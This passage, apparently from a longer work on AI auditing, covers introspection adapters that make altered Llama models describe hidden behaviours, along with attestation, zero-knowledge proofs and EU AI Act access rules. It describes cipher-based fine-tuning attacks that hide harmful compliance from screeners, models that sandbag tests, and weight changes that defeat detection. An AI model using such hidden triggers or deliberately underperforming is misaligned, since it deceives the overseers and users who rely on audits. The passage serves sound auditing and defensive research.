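Goel and colleagues trained an adapter that makes an altered model name its hidden topic, but it was almost useless for other kinds of alterations. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method with a larger model and more varied examples. An auditor can attach the same introspection adapter to any altered version of one particular base model.

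Shenoy and colleagues started with Llama 3.3 70B and made nearly 700 altered versions of it with known behaviours, in eight categories. One version, for example, brought up tidal pools in any context, and another played down fire risks. The researchers asked these versions questions such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. They then trained the adapter to make each version give the right description. If *M* is the base model, Δᵢ the alteration in version *i* and *A* the adapter, training changes only *A* to reduce the average of

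−log *p*(true description of Δᵢ | question), calculated with *M* + Δᵢ + *A*

The same *A* has to work for every Δᵢ, so memorising one description is not enough. In a second stage, the researchers had the adapter describe versions it had not trained on, scored the descriptions for accuracy, and trained it to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones. Their main adapter used six of the eight categories.

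On AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 59% of attempts with this adapter, which Shenoy and colleagues compare with 53% for the next-best tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for continuing raw text with a helper, which would cut the lead to one point. The adapter's advantage is that it is quick to use once trained, but most of the effort comes earlier, in making hundreds of altered models.

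The adapter did well against a kind of attack that is hard to see in the training data. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. A customer can write these examples in a cipher, so that anyone who screens them sees nothing harmful, and the model learns to answer harmful requests in that cipher while still behaving normally in plain language. Shenoy and colleagues made nine such models, each with a different cipher. For each model, they collected the adapter's answers, had a language model condense them into five guesses, and ran that last step five times. At least one guess was right in 26 of the 45 runs (57.8%), and seven of the nine models had at least one run with a right guess.

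The adapter's training data contained no enciphered text. Its reports described the models as complying with harmful requests but never mentioned a cipher, so an auditor would learn about the harmful behaviour but not what triggers it. Shenoy and colleagues also found that introspection adapters often wrongly attribute behaviours from their training examples to a model, especially when attached to the unaltered base model. Several of those examples concerned harmful advice, so the 57.8% would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which the adapter reports the same behaviour in harmless fine-tuned models.

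Shenoy and colleagues also tried an adapter on Cedar and Oak. It described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about them, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that did not sandbag. The difference is real but would be hard to act on with a single suspect model. The adapter could not be given the same false-alarm test as the blue team's methods, because the UK game's harmless models came from other base models and the adapter did not fit them. Shenoy and colleagues describe the result as a signal where existing methods found none. That claim is too strong, because the blue team had caught Cedar by training it on one example.

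On a copy of the model from the hidden-objectives game, the adapter brought out 16 of 52 biases, compared with two when the researchers questioned the model without it. It never revealed the objective that connected them. The adapter also works less well on behaviour that was already in the base model when the adapter was trained. In two tests, the rate of correct descriptions fell from 22–26% to 8–10%.

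In a later study, Merrill and Medley altered the weights of seven fine-tuned models and cut an introspection adapter's detection rate from 100% to between 0% and 20%. The adapter therefore suits a company that offers fine-tuning, since its customers supply data but don't handle the weights. If the adapter found nothing in the hospital's downloaded model, that would be very little evidence that nothing was hidden there.

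### Checking a model that stays sealed

Suppliers often refuse to hand over weights. An auditor can still check that a certain test ran on a certain model, and the first step is for the supplier to publish a hash of the weights file. The supplier cannot then swap in another model without the hash changing. MD5 is too weak for this, so the supplier needs a newer function, such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash.

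Secure hardware offers one kind of check, called attestation. The chip loads the weights and the test program, calculates a hash of each, runs the test, and signs the hashes and the result with a key that its manufacturer built in. The auditor verifies the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones. The supplier never reveals the weights, and the auditor can keep the test questions secret from the supplier. Besides querying the model, the test program could run a probe on the activations, or train the model on one demonstration and report the change in its score. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's resistance to tampering, and the test program, which both sides should be able to read.

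A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in the chip with mathematics. It convinces the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that the supplier knows a set of weights with the published hash, and that these weights produce the stated answers to the test questions. The supplier first turns every step of the calculation into equations. For a ReLU unit whose sum is *s* and whose output is *r*, they are

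*r*(*r* − *s*) = 0, with *r* ≥ 0 and *r* − *s* ≥ 0

If *s* is 3, only *r* = 3 satisfies all three conditions, and if *s* is −3, only *r* = 0 does. The proof shows that all such conditions hold at once without revealing the weights. Multiplications and additions take fairly little computation to prove. Inequalities take more, because these proofs use arithmetic that wraps around, in which "greater than" has no natural meaning, so the supplier has to prove something about the separate digits of each number. A proof can be quick to check, but producing one takes far more computation than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for large language models.

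With either method, the supplier has to publish the hash before it sees the questions, since it could otherwise train a model to pass them. Customers also need some assurance that later answers come from the same weights, such as a signed statement from the chip with each answer.

Neither attestation nor a zero-knowledge proof shows that the test was the right one. A supplier could honestly prove that Jane Street's network returned 0 for a million different texts. It could also give a valid proof of Cedar's low test scores, even though those scores misrepresented what Cedar can do.

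### What European law gives evaluators

The EU AI Act is one of the few laws under which a public authority can demand access to a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the European Commission may evaluate such a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, when the documents the Commission has requested do not settle the question, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

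The Commission may request access through an application programming interface (API), a channel for automated queries, or through other suitable technical means, including source code. The article does not mention weights, activations or permission to fine-tune. The wording about other technical means seems broad enough to cover them, but a provider could dispute a particular request. Source code alone would be of little use because it reveals a model's architecture but almost nothing about what the model learned.

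The Commission can separately demand the technical documentation that providers must keep, which describes the training process and where the data came from. The provider writes this documentation, and it reveals much less than the searchable training data that helped auditors in the hidden-objectives game. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose these fines from August 2026.

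The type of API could make a large difference to an audit's success. AuditBench's best tools need to send raw text or write both sides of a conversation, so an evaluator with only an ordinary chat interface would be closer to the agent that succeeded in 35.5% of attempts than to the one that succeeded in 58.0%.

### Secrecy and open inspection

Suppliers have good reasons to keep weights confidential. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, and anyone who has them can copy the model or train away its safeguards. Giving an auditor a copy creates another opportunity for theft. Training data may contain private information. Auditors also need some secrecy, because a supplier that knows every test in advance can prepare a model for them.

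Supporters of open inspection can answer that outsiders often need to follow up on what they find. The AuditBench agent noticed a pattern, guessed what it meant and asked new questions, and the UK blue team needed a kind of test it had not been allowed to run in the first phase. A sealed test covers only the questions written beforehand. If the supplier also chooses those questions, the auditor is checking little more than whether the supplier calculated the results correctly. Publication would let many more people inspect the model, including some with ideas the official auditors lack.

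Publishing a network does not ensure that anyone finds the fault. Jane Street published its whole network, and Alex still needed days to work it out. The UK blue team had the complete weights of its models and still misclassified most of them. Releasing the weights also gives hostile users the same access as auditors, and hostile users may have more to gain from it.

The experiments support giving deep access to a few auditors, rather than to everyone or no one. The methods that worked best needed raw text, a little training or a search of the training data, and auditors could do all of this on the supplier's own computers under a duty of secrecy. The AI Act already imposes such a duty on the Commission and the experts it appoints. Trade secrets are therefore a strong reason not to publish a model, but a much weaker reason to refuse an auditor access. The auditor should also record a hash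 of the weights, because otherwise nobody could tell whether customers are using the model that passed.
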